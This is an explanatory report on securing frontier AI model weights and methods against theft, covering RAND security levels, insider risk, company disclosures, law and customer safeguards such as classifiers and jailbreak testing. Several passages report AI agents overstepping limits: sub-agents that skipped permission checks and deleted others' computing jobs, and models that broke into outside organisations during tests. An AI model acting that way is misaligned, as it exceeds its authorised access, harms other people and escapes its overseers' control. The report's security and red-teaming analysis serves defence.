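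| Unexpected access to data or networks | 3 | CIA microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy picked up signals from a cipher machine. |
| Physical access | 7 | Criminals posing as night cleaners planted devices that recorded keystrokes at a bank in London. |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Hackers reached the retailer Target's customer data through its heating and ventilation contractor. |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade. |

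RAND also counts one or arguably two cases in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both were leaks rather than break-ins, so they don't contradict Bengio and colleagues, who said they knew of no confirmed theft.

A developer has to defend against all nine groups. Excellent protection against hackers won't help if a backup sits on a neglected server, or if a cleaner can walk into the data centre.

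### The attackers and their chances

RAND classifies attackers by their people, time and money. The weakest class is one person with some skill, several days and up to $1,000. The second is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. The third covers groups such as crime syndicates, with about ten experienced professionals, several months and $1 million. It also includes insiders, because defending against them takes a similar effort.

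States make up the top two classes. In the fourth, 100 specialists work for a year with $10 million and state powers such as intercepting communications. In the fifth, 1,000 people spend years and up to $1 billion, using methods years ahead of anything public. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth, so the kind of attack a model faces depends largely on how badly a government wants it.

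The experts estimated the chance that one operation by each class of attacker would succeed by each route against an average technology company with basic security. RAND combined their answers into scores from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Deceiving staff scored 3 even for amateurs. Bribery scored 1 for the two weakest classes but 4 for crime syndicates. Getting an agent hired by the company scored 1 for the three weakest classes, 3 for an ordinary state operation and 5 for a top-priority one.

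The experts counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, so a high score doesn't mean that a thief would probably get them. A complete theft may take several steps. If it took three independent steps with a 70% chance each, the thief would succeed about 34% of the time. Attackers can also try again, so even a low score isn't fully reassuring.

The scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weak attackers, but disagreed much more about spies, physical break-ins and the abilities of leading states. Many of the national security experts said the public had never heard of the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about. If so, anyone who judges the danger by published cases will underestimate it.

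### The five security levels

Each level should stop one class of attacker, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and RAND doesn't expect it to hold reliably against anyone more capable. The developer encrypts the weights, records who opens them, and requires staff to log in with more than a password. Much of this comes with ordinary commercial products and cloud services.

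At SL2 the developer should be safe from most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or are looking for an easy target. It keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, tracks every copy, and gives staff physical security keys. Outside experts test the defences, and a qualified team is on call day and night. These precautions are well known but hard to apply everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest remaining risks.

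SL3 adds protection against insiders, crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists and industrial spies. The developer stores the weights in a few central places, and even authorised researchers work through software that makes the weights hard to copy. RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people copy the weights, up to 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 run their own programs on them with a strict limit on output. Any supplier that could reach sensitive material has to be as secure as the developer.

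SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers. RAND no longer trusts software alone at this level, so the most important protections have to be built into hardware. The weights are kept on physically separate machines with a hardware limit on how much data can leave. The developer also uses confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only its answers. An attacker who controlled the rest of the computer would still see only encrypted weights.

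The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement. But in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use in AI, and the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical tampering.

SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states care about most. Except in commercial use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Armed guards protect the site, nobody may work on the system alone, and staff regularly inspect every device for signs of tampering. To serve customers, the developer would keep the weights inside tamper-proof devices that can run the model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI when it wrote the study. RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most of these operations.

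The top three levels also require independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. This many layers are needed because states collect software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A few layers may be enough against an attacker who knows two such flaws, but not against one who knows 50. China has an advantage in collecting them because its law requires people who discover flaws to tell the state before telling the company that makes the product.

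The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about what would stop the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. If the second group is right, SL5 would still stop weaker attackers, but a developer would be wrong to rely on it against the strongest ones.

### Why a model's size helps its defender

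A thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out, and frontier models are very large. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes, possibly before the security team had read an alert. If the developer capped the outflow at 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take 100 days, and the thief would have to stay hidden throughout.

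For SL4, RAND suggests a much stricter limit: outgoing data should total about 5% of the weights' size per year, so copying the whole model would take 20 years. Compression can shorten such times, according to research from January 2026. RAND had already advised developers to allow a wide safety margin by assuming that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its real size. That assumption cuts the 100 days in the example to ten and the 20 years to two.

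A strict limit on outgoing data also restricts how many answers the model can send to users. A thousand-word answer takes up roughly 6 kilobytes, so limiting a 1-terabyte model's yearly output to 5% of its size allows about 23,000 such answers a day. A company could run many copies of the model, each with its own limit, but a popular service would need a great many.

That may help explain why the experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would badly hamper legitimate users without stopping thieves. Both groups could be right, because a limit that suits a laboratory with 50 researchers could make a service with millions of customers unworkable.

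A cap on network traffic also can't stop someone from walking out with the weights on a disk, so SL4 combines it with guards and a ban on phones, laptops and USB sticks near the machines.

### Protection against insiders

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major risk because they already have much of the access that an outside thief must first obtain. Other industries have long had the same problem. A court sentenced Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, to four years in prison for stealing the company's trade secrets before boarding a plane to China.

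Even a loyal employee can end up helping a thief. Foreign agents can pretend to work for anyone and invent a cause that suits the person they want to recruit. For example, they might persuade an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak will slow it down. They can also threaten people, or talk them into a minor breach of the rules and then blackmail them with it. Some insiders also do damage by being careless.

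Screening can't reliably find everyone who might give in to such pressure, so the safest approach is to give insiders little opportunity. From SL3 upwards, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy of the weights. At SL4, changes to the code that handles the weights also take effect only after a delay, such as 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to notice a malicious one. These rules also hinder outsiders who have stolen an employee's login, because they face the same limits as that employee.

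At SL3 the developer also checks the background of every employee, repeats extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites an American defence study of employees convicted of taking secret or sensitive material, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That suggests reporting could help, though the study does not show how many innocent employees also seem suspicious to their colleagues.

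SL4 calls for vetting staff much like Americans who work with nuclear weapons. Staff also have a way to report suspicions outside the company, for instance to the FBI, in case a senior executive is involved. The developer also vets its investors, who could press it to weaken its security. At SL5, senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get physical protection so they are harder to threaten.

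These rules are much weaker if the company's leaders are working with the thief. RAND also warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

### What SL4 and SL5 cost

RAND doesn't estimate the cost of either level, but it says SL4 needs a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom should have first-hand experience of capable state hackers. If each member cost $500,000 a year, an invented figure, the team would cost about $50 million a year. Guards, buildings and special hardware would add to that. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on developing one model could probably afford this, so money may not be the main obstacle.

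Some of the work needed to reach SL4 could take years, and spending more would not easily shorten it. Developers may have to change how their data centres are set up, and the standard services of cloud companies probably can't meet SL4. Someone would have to audit the code in every piece of hardware, including AI chips, which were a particularly large gap in 2024. Popular AI software would probably fail the security review because it relies on so much code from elsewhere, so developers would have to put great effort into making it safe or write their own.

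Research would also slow down. Many tools for finding errors in a model or studying how it works need full access to the weights, which even SL3 rules out in most settings. At SL4, the security team can veto decisions about products and working practices, even commercially important ones. At SL5, staff can't connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a fault, even if the service is down. If they lose an encryption key, they can't recover the data.

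If only one developer accepts these delays, it might lose its lead to a less careful rival. The experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity and collaboration.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for an SL5 data centre that it says developers could build now with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction.

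The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency services and trials rather than for general use. They only run models that developers have already trained. Training and research, where people constantly change the software, would need separate protection.

### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

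A thief might instead steal the techniques and design know-how that substantially improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this knowledge.

Such knowledge is valuable because it saves computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. At that rate, two years of progress would cut the amount needed to an eighth. A thief who stole one company's methods would usually gain less, because the figure covers progress across the whole field and researchers have published many of the methods.

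Model weights are large, so a cap on outgoing data makes them harder to steal. The cap can't protect a training method simple enough to explain in a short conversation. Training methods also exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, so a developer can't lock them all in one place. An employee could give one away by talking too freely at a conference or leaving a screen visible.

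Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways such secrets could get out. The experts they consulted considered routes that rely on people highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main remedy they propose is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that each person knows only what they need and few people know everything. This is awkward for researchers, who often make progress by hearing about one another's work.

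They propose five levels for protecting methods, separate from those for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds divided computer networks, programmes against insider threats, and formal rules about which information is secret. At the top two, researchers might have to work in shielded rooms, undergo government-style vetting, and accept limits on their travel and communications. These rules are likely to conflict with productivity more than the rules for weights do, because they affect people's daily work rather than a set of files.

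A developer might reasonably choose a high security level for its weights and a lower one for its methods. But the two aren't entirely separate, because someone who obtains the weights may be able to work out some of the methods behind them.

### What a thief still needs

RAND lists only two other things a thief needs to misuse stolen weights: the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is the design that determines how the weights fit together, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. For models of GPT-4's generation, RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), or less than $7 per million words. A thief who only wanted fraudulent emails or advice would therefore need little money.

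A thief would need suitable computers to run the stolen weights, since a frontier model is far too large for a home computer. A well-funded gang might rent or buy enough machines to run one copy. Running thousands of copies at once, as a state might want to do in a large hacking campaign, would take a data centre.

Setting up a stolen model also takes engineers. The developer's software for running it may not come with the weights, so the engineers might have to write their own and spread the model across many chips. They would also have to remove the model's trained refusals. AI companies and many governments have people who can do this, but a small terrorist group probably doesn't.

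All this takes time, and a stolen model loses value as others catch up. Most estimates put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a gang took three months to get a stolen model working, it might have only one to five months left before it could download a similar model for free. A state could gain much more from the same few months if it used them to find software flaws before defenders did.

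Someone who steals training methods rather than weights still has to collect the data and train a model, which takes thousands of chips and months of work. Stolen methods are therefore most useful to rival companies and to states with their own AI industries, and of almost no use to an ordinary criminal.

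## How well the leading companies guard their models

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not state hackers. The newspaper cited security reviews and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its questions, according to Daily Sabah.

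Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied both companies' security. Gupta quotes her as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which is far below what it would take to stop China. She said that to improve, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. She accepted that this could slow their development of models.

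Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), said the companies are capable of much better security and "should frankly be required" to provide it. She also said their spending on cybersecurity doesn't match how dangerous they say AI is, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

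Faisal reports that Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outsider can read a company's policies but can't test whether its defences work. But RAND could have erred in either direction, by missing good defences that Anthropic keeps secret or by giving it credit for defences that fail in practice. Anthropic also doesn't claim to be at a higher level, which weakens its objection.

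### What Anthropic admits

Anthropic protects its strongest models under its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is different from RAND's similarly named SL3. The standard is meant to protect the models' weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal gangs, activist hackers and corporate spies.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it does not expect its ASL-3 security measures to stop three kinds of attacker: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with resources like a state's, and "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the model weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic says defending against state hackers and such insiders would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

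Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August, kept these exclusions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company added that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop such attackers.

These admissions support Rosen's account. SL3's rules are supposed to restrain insiders such as engineers who work with the weights every day, and Anthropic says it can't reliably restrain them. So Anthropic falls short of SL3 on insiders by its own description, regardless of what RAND was able to see.

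Anthropic names ten of its defences. Several make it harder to use a stolen login. Staff must have a physical security key and a device the company has approved, users of the most powerful accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject commands from unapproved locations. Employees' computers run only approved software. A second employee has to agree before anyone gets access to the weights. Other controls limit how fast data can leave, keep the weights out of unapproved cloud storage, separate the more sensitive networks from the rest, and search activity logs for anything unusual.

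These ten measures would probably defeat most criminals, but none is a hardware barrier around the weights, such as the confidential computing that RAND expects at SL4. The August report names the same ten as the February one. Anthropic may have strengthened them since, but outsiders can't easily tell, because it blacked out caveats on six of the ten and didn't say which six. In February it had marked a redaction on only one. The company may have found more weaknesses since then, or just written more of them down.

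Anthropic also expects protecting its models to get harder, for three reasons that ai.rud.is summarises. It keeps adding computing power from different suppliers, some with better security than others. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences. And as Anthropic makes it harder for customers to misuse or copy its models, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Better filters alone may therefore not keep malicious people out, because a state that can't get what it wants through an account can try to break in instead.

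The models a thief could steal have also become more valuable. The August report revealed an unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff use it heavily for programming, and the company has no plans to sell it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Someone could still steal it, and the newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks that would be "extremely bad" and objects that Anthropic still protects it only to ASL-3.

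Anthropic recommends a much higher security standard than it meets. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, opens with recommendations for the whole industry. These include RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company also plans ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and wants to log all critical development work so that AI can search the records for suspicious behaviour.

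An incident at Anthropic shows that its safeguards still need much improvement. The company was not logging the AI use of an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs belonging to other people. Anthropic learned of this from the deletions rather than from its monitoring. It believes the agent made an honest mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A human insider who was careful not to break anything might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

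### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

Anthropic also offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so machines in their data centres hold copies of the weights. This led to a dispute on the forum LessWrong before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February. In the old policy, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams but not against sophisticated insiders. A critic argued that a cloud company's own espionage team could, with an executive's approval, get almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude, and that Anthropic couldn't withstand such an attack despite having promised to.

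An Anthropic employee replied that people with authorised access form a natural category, regardless of employer, and that Anthropic had excluded the best-placed of them from its promise. The critic answered that almost nobody would read the policy that way. He estimated that the policy would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access to the weights. The critic said this missed the point, because the policy's definition covers anyone with access to the machines, whether or not they are authorised to copy the weights.

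The critic estimated about a 6% chance that, within a year, one of the three companies would think such a theft worth the risk. Someone else in the debate put the chance close to zero, because the theft would be a crime that could send executives to prison and permanently damage the company. The lower estimate seems nearer the truth for a theft that a company's leaders approve. But a foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten a data centre technician without the employer knowing.

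The Anthropic employee agreed to push for clearer wording, but the February 2026 Risk Report repeats the old definition and doesn't specify whether the staff of cloud companies count. RAND's stricter SL3 standard requires any supplier that could access the weights to be as secure as the developer, so Anthropic can't meet it by improving only its own offices and networks.

### What other developers disclose

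OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires strong security for models with dangerous abilities. It lists the kinds of controls required but doesn't name the class of attacker they should stop. In a 2024 post about its research computers, OpenAI described some measures similar to Anthropic's, including requiring several people to approve sensitive access and limiting outgoing traffic.

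Google uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. The first level is lower because Google doesn't expect terrorists to be very capable thieves, whereas a state would badly want an automated researcher. These are only recommendations, and an outsider can't tell from them what level Google has reached.

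Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical. Meta could use the second condition to justify leaving out many protections, because RAND's strictest measures would make a popular service very hard to run. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, said in August 2025 that it intended to stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state. Anthropic's commitment also leaves out thieves who work for states.

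Outsiders can't rank the five companies on this evidence. Anthropic has described its weaknesses in more detail than the others, but that doesn't mean it has more of them. The *Financial Times* gave OpenAI the same grade. No company claims in these documents that it can already stop a determined state.

### Thefts, leaks and break-ins

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of someone stealing a frontier model's weights, and none seems to have come to light in the year since. Some related incidents have become public, and they differ in what people took and how they took it.

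Some model weights have leaked without a break-in, after developers trusted outsiders with them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an older model belonging to the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access.

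Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the FBI or the public, who learned of the break-in from a *New York Times* report in July 2024.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection system to get a key that let them use Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, they had access for about two weeks, although Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. They could send the model requests but could not copy it.

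The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer involved trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large models. He copied the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, he was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. According to prosecutors, he had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building so he would appear to be at work while he was in China.

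In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. A major technology company with an excellent security team had failed for months to notice one employee removing files. The files were PDFs, which are much smaller than model weights, so a cap on outgoing data would probably not have stopped him.

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which doesn't require access to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies it accuses of copying its models. This is slightly reassuring, because a company that already had Claude's weights would have much less need to collect its answers through thousands of false accounts. But it is weak evidence about Chinese intelligence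 agencies, which might steal a model and not share it.

### Why the lack of known thefts is weak evidence

A thief who copies files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice. A government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to use it secretly. A company that discovered a theft would fear for its reputation and contracts, and might have no legal duty to tell the public. We know about the Meta and Mistral leaks because the people responsible put the weights online.

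The companies have been slow to notice other serious incidents. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests that began as early as April 2026, but the company didn't find out until late July. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic found the break-ins by auditing its tests after OpenAI admitted that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told them that Anthropic found these hacks "because they started looking for them".

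Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a misconfiguration in another company's testing environment, which Anthropic probably watched less closely than it watches its weights, so the comparison isn't exact. But a company that can fail for three months to notice what its own models are doing could also miss a skilled spy who is trying to hide.

Hearing of no thefts can be weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we thought there was a 20% chance that some state had stolen a frontier model, and a 25% chance that the public would hear about such a theft. The chance of a theft that the public doesn't hear about would then be 15%, and the chance of no theft 80%. Having heard nothing, we should lower our estimate from 20% to 15 in 95, or about 16%. If the chance of the public hearing about a theft were 90%, we should lower our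 estimate to about 2%.

The second calculation is closer to the truth for gangs and amateurs. They would probably try to sell a stolen model, boast about it or demand a ransom, and any of these could expose them. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals haven't stolen a frontier model, but poor evidence that states haven't. It is also evidence only about the past, and thieves had less to gain from the models of 2023 than they would from Mythos 5 or Model 2.

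States have long stolen from other industries too. Researchers at Harvard and Berkeley have catalogued more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and theft of intellectual property between 1995 and 2024, counting only those that came to light. Spies who went after aircraft designs and chip manufacturing plans are very likely interested in AI as well.

### Discoveries as a target

On 2 December, two days before the *Financial Times* story, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. The same week, eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to move as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

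Gupta writes that the two AI companies had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards. That is a stronger claim than the NSA's warning or Anthropic's description of its own finding as theoretical. The more cautious accounts are more likely to be right, though the companies may know more than they have published.

A discovery made by a model could be worth stealing even without the model's weights. A mathematical method for attacking encryption might take up a few pages, which an employee could photograph or memorise, so limits on outgoing data would not protect it. The same is true of a list of unfixed software flaws that a model has found, which for a time might be as useful to an attacker as the model itself.

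These secrets lose value as defenders change their encryption or install fixes, because the stolen method doesn't work on new messages or updated software. But the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Nobody can re-encrypt a copy that a foreign government already holds, so a thief who got the method could search years of old secrets.

RAND's advice on compartmentalising training methods is probably a better guide to guarding findings like these than its security levels, which are for weights. But a company can't keep such a discovery entirely to itself, because it has to tell the people who must fix the problem, and any of them could leak it.

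### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on the subject. It applies to developers of very large models, and its strictest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and insiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

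The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. A company could write that it makes no attempt to stop state hackers and still comply, as long as it kept its other promises. It also doesn't have to report every theft. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so under that rule a developer wouldn't have to report losing its best model to a foreign government until someone was hurt.

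The RAISE Act, as New York legislators passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even before any harm occurred. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, and it now appears to have the same gap. From 1 January 2027, developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

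The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to decide which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The code calls for encrypted weights, a register of every place where they are stored, strict limits on access, and independent security reviews. A company that suffers a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the theft of its weights, must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

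The code still doesn't clearly require protection against attacks by states. A draft from March 2025 set RAND's SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum, but the final version doesn't mention a RAND level. Companies also don't have to apply the security measures to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still provide "adequate" cybersecurity under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, which for a large company is a far bigger threat than California's $1 million penalty. The Commission may have to decide whether a developer can promise to guard against insiders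 but exclude those closest to the weights.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could examine how well a company protects its weights, and the board might act on a bad report. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Khanna's letter of 30 September had even less force, because he was in the minority party on his committee and could not use a subpoena to compel an answer. He asked the companies what attempts at theft they knew of, which American law mostly doesn't require them to report. If they reply only in private, Congress may learn something about the record of theft without the public learning it.

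Anthropic wants a federal law that mainly requires testing and disclosure. In its June proposal, Anthropic (2026) says developers should publish a risk report at least every six months, but concedes that transparency alone isn't enough for advanced AI. Its own reports support this, since they show that the company can't protect its models from a determined state, yet neither the public nor a federal regulator can order it to improve its security.

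### The case for government help, and the objections

Rosen argues that AI companies can't close the gap by themselves and need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the American government. Anthropic also told the *Financial Times* that protecting weights requires continued cooperation between companies and governments.

The strongest reason for intelligence agencies to help AI companies guard their models is that companies can't prepare for attacks they have never heard of, and many major state operations stay secret. Agencies could warn a developer that a particular supplier or employee was a target, and test its defences using methods that aren't public. They can also check an applicant's foreign contacts more thoroughly than an employer can.

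A theft would harm many people besides the company's shareholders, so a developer that thinks only about its own losses will spend too little on security. This is a reason for governments to get involved, though not necessarily to pay for the security. Neuberger would rather require the companies to do more. A government could combine help with requirements by sharing its intelligence only with developers that reach a required level of security.

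Some objections are about cost and fairness. These companies are rich, and taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay to protect a private firm's product. Strict government vetting could exclude many of the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on, and large developers could adapt to it more easily than small ones.

Others are about the influence a government gains over a developer by vetting its staff and watching its networks. In February the Pentagon threatened to restrict the use of Claude because Anthropic wouldn't remove limits on what the military could do with it. If the Pentagon had also controlled Anthropic's security, it would have had another way to pressure the company.

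Governments don't always keep secrets well either. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained hacking tools from the NSA and began publishing them in 2016. The WannaCry attackers used one of them the following year. Storing a company's model weights on government computers would give thieves another place to look. Briefings and security tests from an intelligence agency would not create a similar risk, because the agency would not need a copy of the weights.

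## Keeping malicious customers out of a closed model

Very few people could steal a closed model's weights, but almost anyone can open an account and ask the model questions. To keep dangerous customers out, developers check customers' identities, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen requests and answers, watch accounts over time, and ban or report people who break the rules. These measures stop many people who openly ask for something dangerous, but they work much less well against patient people whose requests look ordinary.

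### What each safeguard can catch

A company can ask new customers for a phone number and a payment card, and can turn away customers from certain countries. Asking for these details deters people who don't want to be traced, and it gives the police leads. But criminals can use false or stolen details, and a company that knows a customer's real name still knows little about what they are planning. In an April 2026 memo quoted by Lawfare, the White House said that foreign organisations copying American models had used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. Attackers can also take over an honest customer's account. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers do this and then use Claude against that customer's systems.

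Trained refusals work on any subject, including those for which nobody has built a filter. Anthropic says people review Claude's answers during training and reinforce the safer ones over thousands of rounds, so that Claude learns to recognise harmful requests disguised as role-play. But a customer who says they are testing their own company's network may well be telling the truth, and the model can't check such claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

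Classifiers are a useful second barrier because a trick that works on the model may not work on a separate program. Prompts that get around safeguards are called jailbreaks. Anthropic describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5, the previous version, as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". When it released Fable 5.1, it had found no jailbreak of critical severity for that model, but a criminal who found one would have no reason to report it.

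Anthropic said in 2025 that it pays researchers who report jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them. American and British government testers also probe its safeguards. thezvi concludes from the August 2026 Risk Report that the British testers are much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods are. If one outside team can do that, there are probably more jailbreaks to find.

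Anthropic rates jailbreaks on a draft scale from 0 to 4, based on how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort they take to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of them. In its example, a jailbreak that made a model reveal Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. By this reasoning, a jailbreak of a closed model also matters less once an open-weight model can do the same thing.

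A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a plan spread over several weeks, because each question may be harmless by itself. Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data from customers' use of its most capable models for 30 days, so that it can search for such plans across many requests. It caught several of the account takeovers only by searching in this way. Such monitoring usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, and it reduces customers' privacy. Some businesses use Claude on the condition that Anthropic keeps none of their data, and heavily regulated ones are likely to leave, according to ai.rud.is.

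When Anthropic (2025) discovered an extortion operation that used Claude, it banned the accounts and built a classifier to detect that kind of activity. A banned customer can come back under another name or go to another company, but a new classifier works against everyone who tries the same thing.

Bans also affect innocent people. Customers appealed about 52,000 bans in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic overturned about 1,700 of them, or 3%. The company was reviewing its own decisions, so some of the other 97% may also have been mistaken.

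A company can report malicious customers to the authorities, who can arrest them. From January to June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that passes them on to police. In 12,614 cases, software had matched a file to known child abuse material. Someone planning an attack is much harder to recognise, because there is no list of known plots to match their words against.

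### Why an accurate filter flags mostly innocent people

Malicious customers are so rare that even a very good filter will flag far more innocent people than malicious ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1.2 billion people use a model and 1,200 of them, or one in a million, are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious users finds 1,188 and misses 12. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags about 1.2 million innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 flagged people is malicious.

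The developer can't reasonably ban all these people or report them to the police. Spending ten minutes on each case would take its staff about 200,000 hours, a year's work for 100 people. A large company could afford that, but ten minutes may not be enough to tell a crime novelist from a poisoner.

A filter that caught every malicious user would find only 12 more. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.001% of innocent users instead of 0.1%, it would flag about 12,000 of them, and one in 11 flagged users would be malicious.

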